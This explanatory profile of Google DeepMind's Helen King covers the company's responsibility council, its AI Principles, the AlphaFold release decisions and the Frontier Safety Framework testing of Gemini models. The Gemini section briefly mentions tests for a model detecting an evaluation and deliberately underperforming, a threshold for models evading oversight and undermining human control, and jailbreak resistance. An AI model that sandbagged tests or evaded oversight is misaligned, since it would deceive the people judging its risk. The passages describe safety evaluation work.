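# Helen King of Google DeepMind on responsibility reviews and safe deployment

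## Who Helen King is and what her review council does

Helen King is the Google executive who leads the company's AI responsibility team, about 90 people who test AI models for severe risks and study how the models affect users. She rose through Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, to become its vice president of responsibility and co-chair of its Responsibility and Safety Council. The council is an internal group that reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published rules for developing and using AI. Her team left the laboratory for Global Affairs, Google's lobbying and public policy division, under a reorganization planned for early September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

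### From games to responsibility

King studied computer science and avoided the courses on AI. She worked as a game producer, then joined DeepMind as a research program manager, planning and coordinating scientists' work, while the company was still operating in secret. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in 2010 and, according to Prospect magazine, chose games as its first focus, so King came from the field in which the lab was testing its work. She came to responsibility work from managing technical projects rather than from ethics or law, which may be why her public remarks dwell on practical matters such as how to test a model and what to call the test.

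By August 2024, King was senior director of responsibility. Robertson (2024), in *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Helen King*, an interview for POLITICO's technology newsletter, introduced her as one of Google's top decision-makers on AI risk and governance. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) gave her the same title on February 4, 2025. She signed the company post *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) as vice president on February 18, 2026, so she was promoted between February 2025 and February 2026.

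King also co-wrote company posts on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's protocols for spotting and responding to model capabilities that could cause severe harm. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the first version, and *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the third.

The company changed a great deal during her time there. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and ran it alongside its own research team, Google Brain, until April 2023, when it merged the two as Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind lists among Brain's contributions the image generator Imagen, a speech model covering more of the world's languages, and a robot system that used a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text). The merged laboratory set out to deliver "research breakthroughs and transformative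 products." In the winter of 2024–25, *The Future According to Google* (McCracken, 2024) described it as the "engine room" of all of Google, in a race with OpenAI to bring AI to market. Its Gemini models now run inside products that billions of people use.

Reviewing is a different job when a laboratory supplies Google's products, because a delay holds up other divisions and gives competitors time. At a laboratory that mostly publishes research, a review can concentrate on what to publish and in what form, and a delay has little effect outside the field.

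Hassabis led the laboratory through the merger and the years after it. On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced leadership changes in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Google shifted its AI leadership from London to California under Koray Kavukcuoglu, and Hassabis stepped back for reasons that remain in dispute.

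### How the council works

The Responsibility and Safety Council took shape in 2018. Lila Ibrahim joined DeepMind that year as its first chief operating officer. In *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly*, Ibrahim (2022) recalled that one of her first initiatives was formalizing a leadership group to advise on the risks and social impact of research. The word "formalizing" suggests that a looser group already existed. Ibrahim did not use the council's present name, but the dates are consistent. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), written for the British government that October, said the council had been meeting regularly for "more than five years." Harry McCracken's December 2024 profile of King in Fast Company also points to 2018.

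Ibrahim and King co-chair the council, according to the *Responsibility & Safety* page on Google DeepMind's website as of March 2026. The other members are senior leaders of the laboratory who serve in rotation, and the company wants them to represent its different teams and functions. The Next Web's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), based on an interview with Ibrahim, describes what is almost certainly the same body as a mix of machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and specialists in safety, security and policy. The members have a wide range of expertise, but they all work for the company. Outside experts advise on particular projects, but the company does not describe any of them as members.

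In its 2023 response, Google DeepMind described how a model reaches the council. The Responsible Development and Innovation team first works with researchers to find out whether a proposed model or update might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, the team and the developers write a standardized Ethics and Safety Assessment. It lists the model's specific risks and benefits, how each might appear in practice, and how the developers plan to address the risks. They revise it as the model develops. Leading models also go through evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. In 2023, the evaluations for deployed language models covered harmful content, fairness and inclusion. Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, were still in development.

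The council reads the assessment and test results, then advises for or against further development or deployment. It can also attach safety and ethics conditions to a project and prompt teams to invent new safeguards. The company's example of such a safeguard is SynthID, a tool that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated material.

The council reviews research and collaborations as well as models. The Next Web reported that the review committee regularly discussed possible changes to research areas, ways to spread a technology's benefits, and which projects needed outside consultation. The release of AlphaFold, the laboratory's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, involved such consultation.

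It is less clear whether the council can block anything. The company uses the word "recommendations," which does not imply a veto. In its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, Google wrote that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases," and the passage on governance forums does not mention the council. The council may give advice earlier and leave the final decision to the forum, or the forum may have taken over some of the council's work on models. The website still described the council as active a month later, which supports the first explanation but does not confirm it. The council's influence may well exceed its formal power, because a project team would find it awkward to ignore a body chaired by the chief operating officer. The company's account of the council includes no example of a model that the council stopped.

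King's council reviews the laboratory's present work. The similarly named AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for machines with human-level cognitive abilities. It focuses on powerful systems that may exist in the future. The company says the two councils work closely together. Google has three other groups with related tasks.

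| Body | Who sits on it | Task | Date of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Senior leaders of Google DeepMind, in rotation | Reviews research, projects and collaborations; recommends whether and on what terms a model proceeds | October 2023, March 2026 |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg leads it; the company names no other members | Guards against extreme risks from future AGI systems | March 2026 |
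| Launch Review forum | Not stated | Approves releases of Google DeepMind's models | February 2026 |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior management and members of Alphabet's board | Advises the board and management on the long-term effects of AGI | February 2026 |
| Responsible AI Council | Senior Google executives | Assesses new and high-risk issues in developing and deploying models | October 2023 |

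In its accounts of King's council, Google DeepMind names only the two chairs. It does not explain how long members serve or how they settle disagreements, and it does not give the number of projects reviewed or turned back. The company says on its website that the council advises on its "highest impact work", but not who decides which work qualifies. That decision matters because a project that never reaches the council gets no recommendation. The company also does not identify who can overrule the council's advice. Outsiders can therefore describe the procedure in some detail but cannot judge how strict it is.

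### The standard it applies

Google introduced the AI Principles in 2018. The version in force in 2023, which Google DeepMind reproduced for the British government, had two parts. The first listed seven objectives for every AI application. Applications should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available only for uses that fit the other principles. Most of these are matters of degree, so reviewers could disagree about how much privacy or testing is enough.

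The second part listed four areas in which Google would not design or deploy AI:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies made mainly to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

In February 2025 Google replaced this text and removed the list of excluded areas. The principles now commit the company to developing AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. They also call for human oversight and due diligence to keep the work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

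Some of the old list survives in that wording. The ban on "overall harm" was always a weighing test, since Google allowed itself to proceed with a risky technology when the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. International law and human rights are still mentioned, but as an aim of oversight rather than a limit on what Google will build. The promises on weapons and surveillance are gone, so a council member who objects to a weapons project can no longer point to a rule, as they could in 2023, and has to persuade colleagues that the risks are too great. The old rules also needed interpretation, since much depended on what counted as a technology's "principal purpose", but the new wording leaves more to the judgment of a group that deliberates in private.

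DeepMind also had its own Operating Principles, which The Next Web reported in June 2023 ruled out some work, including autonomous weapons. If those still apply, the council has a firmer standard than Google's current AI Principles provide. But the company's March 2026 description of the council mentions only the AI Principles.

King has endorsed the principles since the revision. In their February 2026 post, she and Richardson called them "north star standards" for research, product development and business decisions. The post does not mention the deleted list.

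### What King says about responsibility

King argues for open conversation about responsibility inside the company. Ibrahim, who assembled the review group, says this practice began with its first meetings. She gave the group no name or specific objective until it had met several times, because she wanted members to talk candidly about what responsibility meant to them before they had a task to defend. She says those first conversations built trust, which made it easier to air disagreements later. She connects this to *kaizen*, the Japanese idea of continuous small improvements, which works only if everyone who works with a system looks for its weaknesses and is willing to admit that something may be broken. By 2022 the company had also begun to hold Responsible AI Community sessions for staff from different teams, and several hundred people had signed up.

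This makes sense, because the engineers who build a model are often the first to notice a problem with it, and a review council depends on what they choose to put in an assessment. But this candor requires privacy, so outsiders can't see the results. The argument also depends on employees being able to raise concerns without hurting their careers, and on someone with authority then acting on those concerns. Ibrahim's essay describes the conversations in some detail but gives no case in which one changed a decision.

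In her interview with Robertson, King discussed how far the AI community still has to go in learning to evaluate its own tools, and how AI might influence human decisions. She also wanted the field to agree on what "red-teaming" is. The term means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses, but practitioners disagree on what it covers. In its February 2026 report, Google uses it for both unscripted manual attacks by specialists and large-scale automated attacks. When a company announces that it has red-teamed a model, readers learn little unless they know which of these it did, for how long, and with what access to the model. The definition matters to a council that relies on test results, because it has to know what the testers did.

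King was more hopeful when she spoke to Semafor in February 2025 about "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Tom Lue, then the laboratory's general counsel and head of governance, stressed that such models bring a new type of capability, so tests and safeguards have to change. King saw an advantage in the written steps, which may give people more insight into how a model operates. She likened this to a school exam that requires pupils to show their work. The comparison is apt, but a pupil can get the answer one way and write down another, and a model's written steps help a reviewer only as far as they reflect what the model actually did. A year later Google still listed monitoring reasoning processes as a subject of joint research with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

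The statement on responsibility that King signed with Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, is broader. It describes responsibility as "not only about stopping bad outputs" but also about giving people wide access to AI tools. It is uncertain how much of this is King's own voice, because nearly the same sentences appear in the foreword to the Google report, which Richardson signed alone. If withholding a useful system counts as a failure of responsibility, then a review council must also weigh the harm that caution can do, and must justify a recommendation to delay just as it would a recommendation to release. The laboratory had faced that choice with AlphaFold, when it asked more than 30 outside experts how to share the system's predictions and what might go wrong if it did.

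## How outside advice shaped the release of AlphaFold

In August 2024, Robertson asked King for an underrated big idea. King said that when making decisions, a lab should first assemble a team from several disciplines, then consult third parties who can add specialist knowledge and "introduce a position we might not have thought about." She said this was a core part of how the company made decisions about AlphaFold's release. The company consulted experts in biology, pharma, biosecurity and human rights, and their advice helped it see how to balance benefits and risks.

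The order makes sense because a mixed team can catch a problem while a model is still easy to change. But its members share an employer and probably some blind spots. Outsiders know things the lab does not, and they risk less by saying the lab is wrong. The company still chooses whom to ask, what to ask them and what to do with the answers.

King did not specify which AlphaFold she meant, and the company released its two main versions on very different terms. AlphaFold 2 came out in 2021 with open code and a public database. AlphaFold 3 came out as a website in May 2024, three months before the interview, and the company withheld the code. Of the company's two accounts of its consultations, only the one on AlphaFold 2 mentions human rights experts. This hints that she meant AlphaFold 2, but she may have meant the whole program. She is not an author of either account, and neither describes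 her part in the decisions.

### Why a map of proteins worries anyone

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 structures were known, compared with billions of sequences. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence. In 2020 it entered CASP, a blind test on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Its median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

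Drugs and antibodies work by attaching to particular places on a protein, so knowing the protein's shape helps researchers work out where to aim. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's own account of its safety work, describes how a team at Oxford used AlphaFold to help determine the full structure of a protein on the malaria parasite. The team then showed where antibodies that block transmission bind to that protein.

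Similar knowledge about a virus or a toxin could, in principle, help someone make it more harmful. Biosecurity specialists worry most about design tools, which propose new proteins. Griffin and colleagues stress that AlphaFold is not a design tool but grant that it has supported progress in protein design. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues argue for more openness and point out that researchers extended AlphaFold 2's open code for design work. A risk assessment limited to what AlphaFold itself does would therefore miss some of what its release made possible.

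### AlphaFold 2: the experts argued for openness

DeepMind began to study the consequences of releasing AlphaFold while preparing for the 2020 test. Many of the questions lay outside its expertise, so it consulted 30 or more outsiders, including leaders in biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) recounts what the company took from those conversations.

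DeepMind was initially cautious about accidental or deliberate harm, including harm from combining AlphaFold with other technologies. Discussions with outside experts persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because many practical barriers would remain. Future advances would need their own careful evaluation. Many of the experts also argued strongly that free and widespread access would do the most good.

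AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, and DeepMind had considered leaving out the parts with low scores. Outside experts convinced the company to keep them and advised it on how to display them. A biologist who sees a low score knows to use another method, but a gap in the data would leave them unsure. King hopes outsiders will bring unexpected positions like this one. The experts also urged the company to support neglected fields, and it formed a partnership with a nonprofit that develops drugs for Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

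The internal review committee, apparently King's council under an earlier name, then endorsed a set of releases:

- On July 15, 2021, DeepMind published its method and the source code. Hassabis called this a first step toward the "broad, free access" the company had promised, according to Fortune (2021).
- On July 22, it opened a free database with EMBL-EBI, a public bioinformatics institute. The first release included predictions for every protein in the human body. Experiments had until then covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.
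- In July 2022, the two partners expanded the database to more than 200 million structures, nearly every protein known to science.

*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 4.5 million people had used the database's website by November 2025. In September 2022 DeepMind said it knew of no misuse. This is only partly reassuring, because people who download open code do not have to tell anyone what they do with it.

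Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote this account of their own company's success more than a year after the launch, and they name none of the experts. But their story about the low-confidence predictions is more convincing than a general statement that advice was valuable, because it is specific and they concede that the company's first idea was the worse one.

### AlphaFold 3: a similar finding on risk, much less access

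Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 on May 8, 2024. Isomorphic is a drug discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, spun out of DeepMind. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. In the companies' tests, it correctly predicted 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, against 52% for the best earlier software (Kahn, 2024, *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*). Isomorphic was already using it to look for drugs, and had partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis.

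The safety review followed the company's usual process, in which outside experts help with the assessment and King's council gives further feedback. Griffin and colleagues say the company consulted more than 50 experts, in fields from DNA synthesis and virology to national security. That total covers AlphaFold's whole history, so it presumably includes the 30 or more from the first round. The company does not say how many of them advised on AlphaFold 3.

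It concluded that the model could be "safely released" and brought no material increase in risk compared with other publicly available structure prediction tools. This is a sensible test for a single release, because withholding something that people can find elsewhere achieves little. Its weakness is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. AlphaFold 2 had already become one of the available tools, so a series of models could each pass while the total capability available to the public rose a great deal. Griffin and colleagues touch on a related problem when they list evaluating whole suites of biotechnologies, instead of one at a time, as future work.

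The company found the model safe to release but limited access to it. Scientists could use a free website for non-commercial work only, with a limit of ten predictions a day and a fixed list of small molecules. The paper in Nature came with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a computer cannot run. The company withheld the code and the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Griffin and colleagues present only one restriction as a biosecurity measure, and it is much narrower. The website would block a small number of viral protein sequences, as a trial of screening methods for more powerful models in future.

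Another reason the company gave for confining the model to a website was that this struck the right balance between enabling research and protecting commercial interests, according to a Nature news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

### The scientists' objection

Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, told GEN for its article *AlphaFold 3 Angst* that biologists had "emails flying" within an hour of the AlphaFold 3 paper's publication, asking each other how anyone could test its claims. She and nine colleagues wrote an open letter to Nature's editors.

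The signatories complained in part that other scientists could not check the paper's claims. Roland Dunbrack, one of the signatories, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. One of the paper's central claims concerned new drug-like molecules, which the website did not accept. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and the result might not match the original.

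The letter was also about reuse. Scientists had adapted AlphaFold 2 for uses its developers had not planned, and had learned a lot by studying where it failed. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University said that nobody could do this for AlphaFold 3 without the weights. Dunbrack conceded that the website would serve a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins, but researchers who develop new methods need to run a model in bulk.

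Outside researchers could still do some checking. Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* assessed the model's predictions in the next round of the blind test, which was held while the model was available only through the website. Nature defended publication in an editorial, arguing that most research is privately funded and never reaches a journal, so journals should work with companies to bring more of it through peer review. AlQuraishi and Wankowicz replied that the journal was holding academics to a stricter standard than companies.

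Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, brought biosecurity into the dispute when she told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that decisions about unpublished code take many factors into account, including "the potential implications for biosecurity." She was describing a general policy and did not say that biosecurity had decided this case. It would have been a strange reason, since John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, had just told reporters that the benefits far outweighed the marginal risk.

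Google DeepMind gave way quickly. After more than 500 people signed the letter, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic said on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The daily limit on the website rose to 20. By the end of May the letter had more than 1,000 signatures, and an essay in Undark warned that a post on X was not a binding agreement.

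The company kept its promise and released the code on November 11, 2024, for non-commercial use. Academics could apply for the weights, and in a message to a university mailing list that day, Tom (2024) put the wait for approval at two to three days. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) linked the original paper's record to the code. University researchers could now check the model and run it in bulk. Drug companies still could not use it, and that was the restriction that mattered most to Isomorphic's business.

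In her interview, King offered AlphaFold as a model of how to use outside advice. At the time, the company had promised to release the code of AlphaFold's newest version but had not yet done so. Public protests by scientists had led to the biggest change in that version's terms, and nothing suggests that the company's advisers had asked for that change. The published interview, which POLITICO edited and condensed, does not mention the dispute.

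### What the advisers could and could not settle

After both rounds of outside advice, the company believed that AlphaFold added little danger. Yet it released the code of one version and withheld the code of the other, so its view of the risk cannot explain the difference. Its commercial position had changed between the two releases. Isomorphic launched in 2021, and by 2024 it had partners and drug projects that could benefit from exclusive use of the model. King described the release strategy as a balance of benefits and risks, which leaves out the company's revenue.

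AlphaFold 3's block on viral sequences seems to be purely a safety measure, since it earns Isomorphic nothing. The ban on commercial use protects a business and would hardly stop an attacker, who would ignore the license. The fixed list of small molecules keeps rivals from testing drug candidates, but it could also stop someone from modeling how a poison binds to a human protein, though Griffin and colleagues do not present it as a safeguard.

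The decision to withhold the code is the hardest to judge. There was a respectable safety argument for it, because the website's block on viral sequences no longer applied to academics once they could run the model on their own machines. But the company did not make this argument, and it published pseudocode that helped others rebuild the system. By February 2026 similar models had come close to matching AlphaFold 3, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Keeping the code closed for longer would at most have delayed access to a model of this kind outside the website.

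Biosecurity groups have proposed ways to handle such choices. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) explores "managed access", which gives users different levels of access according to their needs. AlphaFold 3's later terms resemble this in form, although they sort people by whether they work at a university rather than by how much danger they pose. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) calls for limits in proportion to the risk, because the same tools matter for vaccines, agriculture and medicine. By that standard, the safety case for AlphaFold 3's broader limits was weak, since the company had found no material increase in risk to justify hindering research.

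Advice is easiest to credit for a decision when following it has a downside for the company, as may have been the case with AlphaFold 2. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold free caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. If so, the first release supports King's claim better than the second does. But Hassabis might have chosen free access without any advisers.

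The next model is harder to judge, because there are both safety and commercial reasons to keep it closed. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug design system that it says more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult benchmark. The company has no plans to reveal how the system works. In July, Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), written with Isomorphic, described a unit that would use IsoDDE to help governments and nonprofits during outbreaks, as part of a program that also aims to prevent misuse. Experts could advise on whether releasing such a system would be dangerous, but their answer would not settle whether Isomorphic should give up a commercial advantage. With AlphaFold 3, a favorable answer on safety did not lead to the code being opened. Outsiders could tell the two motives apart only if the company published its advisers' recommendations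 and its reason for each limit.

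## How Gemini models are tested and cleared for release

Gemini is harder to review than AlphaFold because one general model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and try to change a user's mind. Google tests the leading Gemini versions for several kinds of severe harm. The newest of these with a full set of safety documents is Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on September 30, 2026. AFP reports in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the company withheld Argon from the public at first. Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that its first users were a small group of cybersecurity partners.

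### The Frontier Safety Framework

The rules for such a release come from the Frontier Safety Framework, which the company launched in May 2024. King told Robertson three months later that she was "particularly proud" of it. Under the framework, Google identifies the main ways a model could contribute to a disaster, then sets a "critical capability level", the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets five of these levels.

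| Risk area | A model reaches the critical level when it... | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
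| Faster AI research | has been used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Automated AI research | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organization RAND and describe how well a company protects a model's weights from theft. They matter because a thief with the weights could remove the safeguards. Google added level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but not the most capable states.

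The three misuse thresholds depend on forecasts of harm. A test can show that a model answers difficult questions about viruses, but somebody still has to estimate how many more attacks would follow and how bad they would be. The framework puts no number on "severe." In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it based such estimates on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgment. It called them highly uncertain because there is little history to base them on.

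Google also sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level, so that a model does not cross that level unnoticed between rounds of testing. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which cover significant but not severe harm. One concerns weapons, and the other concerns a model that can understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

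When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyzes the risk and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually add safeguards, but if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. Moving the threshold is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but the framework does not commit Google to telling the public about the change.

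A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case before it is released outside Google. A safety case is a written argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In September 2025, the third version of the framework extended the requirement to some uses inside Google. Flynn and colleagues explain that a model able to speed up AI research could be dangerous even if only Google's staff use it.

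A release doesn't prove that a model stayed below the critical levels. Google weighs how well the safeguards resist attack, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rival models can already do. If a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker protection, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Google reasoned the same way about AlphaFold 3. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Google partly acknowledges this problem in its framework, which states that some of the safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them.

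### Argon, from testing to monitoring

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, assesses the model in the framework's three misuse areas and for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The testers also had to consider elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance, because otherwise a low score may only mean that they asked badly. In the weapons tests, the report examines whether Argon can recognize an evaluation and deliberately underperform, which would make it look safer than it is.

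Google concludes that Argon brings "no significant end-to-end acceleration" to AI research, though some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. These findings put Argon below the two research thresholds, but they rest partly on evidence that only Google has. The framework lets the company judge this risk from its own progress, on the assumption that no outsider will try harder than Google to speed up AI research with a Google model. That assumption is plausible, but this approach leaves outsiders with almost nothing to check.

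The decision on cybersecurity had been closer for some time. According to an outside tracker of safety reports, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) shows that the earlier model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Giving Argon to security specialists first fits that history, since they could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had it.

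The report describes independent outside testing in each misuse area. This is a stronger check than the consultations over AlphaFold, because testers with access to the model can discover things the company missed, while advisers mostly respond to what the company tells them. Its strength depends on how much time and access the testers have, and on how free they are to publish findings Google dislikes.

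In its February progress report, Google (2026) described several layers of safeguards: two kinds of further training that make its models follow its content policies, and filters outside the model that catch harmful requests and answers. For Argon, Google tested whether the protections against cyber and weapons misuse cover the right requests and how well they withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions). The report has no matching tests for manipulation. This may be because a filter needs a definition of what to catch, and a manipulative conversation is much harder to define than a request for a nerve agent.

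Google also monitors use after launch, acts against accounts that break its rules, and has a trusted access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

The decision to release is the hardest step to see. Under the framework, a model goes out only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't name that body, which could be the Launch Review forum, with King's council advising earlier. Outsiders cannot see what the reviewers disagreed about, which conditions they set, or what part King played in the decision. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on October 13, about a month after King's team was due to move to the policy division.

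Under a looser rule for small releases, Google may give a model to a few trusted testers without first measuring it against the critical levels, provided the same unnamed body accepts the risk. This rule would have allowed Google to give Argon to its partners before the full assessment was complete. The report's October date does not show whether Google did so, since it may have finished testing well before publishing the report.

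Google repeats the full assessment only when a new version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier case for release. To decide, it looks at benchmarks and may run shorter versions of the danger tests. This check is important because updates come quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a public list, has cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated July 21, August 13 and September 2, 2026. The newest is built on the one before it, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Several small gains could add up to a large one, so it matters that Google compares each version, as the framework requires, with the last one it fully assessed rather than the last one it released.

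Google soon replaced Argon as its strongest model. On October 28, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced a successor with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. It became available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10, according to Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The laboratory's list of model cards still had no entry for Carbon on November 23. Google may have published Carbon's test results elsewhere, but readers would look for them in that list.

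If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that Google has not contained, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments, but it makes no similar promise to the public. Such vagueness is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found their commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to check afterward whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median, so by this measure Google could improve its framework considerably by adopting its competitors' practices.

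### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had been slower to publish before. On March 25, 2025, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use without releasing any information about safety testing, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Nine days later, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that Google hadn't published a model card because it considered the release "experimental."

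Critics thought Google had broken the commitments it made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release and that the documents were "forthcoming." Google published a six-page model card later in April. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance specialist, called its information on safety evaluations "meager." Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate."

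Google's defense was that the full account would come later. The May update of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the family becomes generally available. This suits a company that changes its models every few weeks, since a long report on a preview may soon be out of date. But a preview can do as much damage as a finished product if as many people can use it.

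The "experimental" label is also a weak defense, because Google's current framework treats a release as low-risk when it is small, private and limited to particular groups, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to everyone. Google says it tested the model first, and its critics mainly objected that it published so little. Still, the delay in publishing left outsiders unable to judge the tests during the weeks when the model was new and its risks were least understood. King's role in the timing is not known.

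The company then began publishing its cards sooner. The card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated November 18, 2025, the day the model was released, and Argon's card came out about two weeks after its partners got access. Carbon's absence from the list suggests that the company still does not consistently publish cards promptly.

### King's doubts about evaluations

Well before these disputes, King was cautious about testing. When Robertson asked her in August 2024 which technology was overhyped, she named tools for evaluating AI. She said the attention was "somewhat premature" because the field was young and it was not yet clear what makes an evaluation good. The answer was frank, since her council relied on such tests. It is also a little at odds with her pride in the framework, because the framework's thresholds are only as useful as the tests that detect them.

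Models now undergo more tests, and companies report more about them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, to assess safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three reports were among the most detailed that developers had published, but each included useful details that the others left out. A reporting standard helps readers see what a company did, but not whether the test measured the right thing, which was King's deeper worry.

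In 2024 the main worry was that a test might be badly designed. Argon's testers also had to consider whether the model had detected that it was being tested. Google says its risk assessments still involve "some level of subjective analysis."

King also wanted governments to help companies, academics and civil society agree on terms, such as red-teaming, before writing detailed requirements into law. The meaning of red-teaming remains unsettled even inside Google. Version 3.1 of the framework uses it for both attempts to get past a model's safeguards and simulated attacks by well-resourced groups on the company's security. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. The same version introduced a glossary that defines many terms, including alert thresholds and safety cases, but not red-teaming.

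Governments began making rules before the vocabulary was settled. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies and cites two newer sources of rules, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53. King had a point, because a law that requires red-teaming without defining it encourages companies to choose the least demanding version. But waiting for agreement would also have been risky, because companies were already releasing these models and practitioners often settle on a definition only when a rule forces them to.

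Of King's interests, persuasion is the one most clearly reflected in the framework. She told Robertson that she often went back to *Yes!*, a book on the psychology of persuasion, and thought about how AI might influence people's decisions. The first version of the framework had no threshold for harmful manipulation. Version 3 added one thirteen months after the interview, and King co-wrote the post announcing it. She may have pushed for the change, but she had also said that colleagues were working on the subject, and the post credits the company's earlier research.

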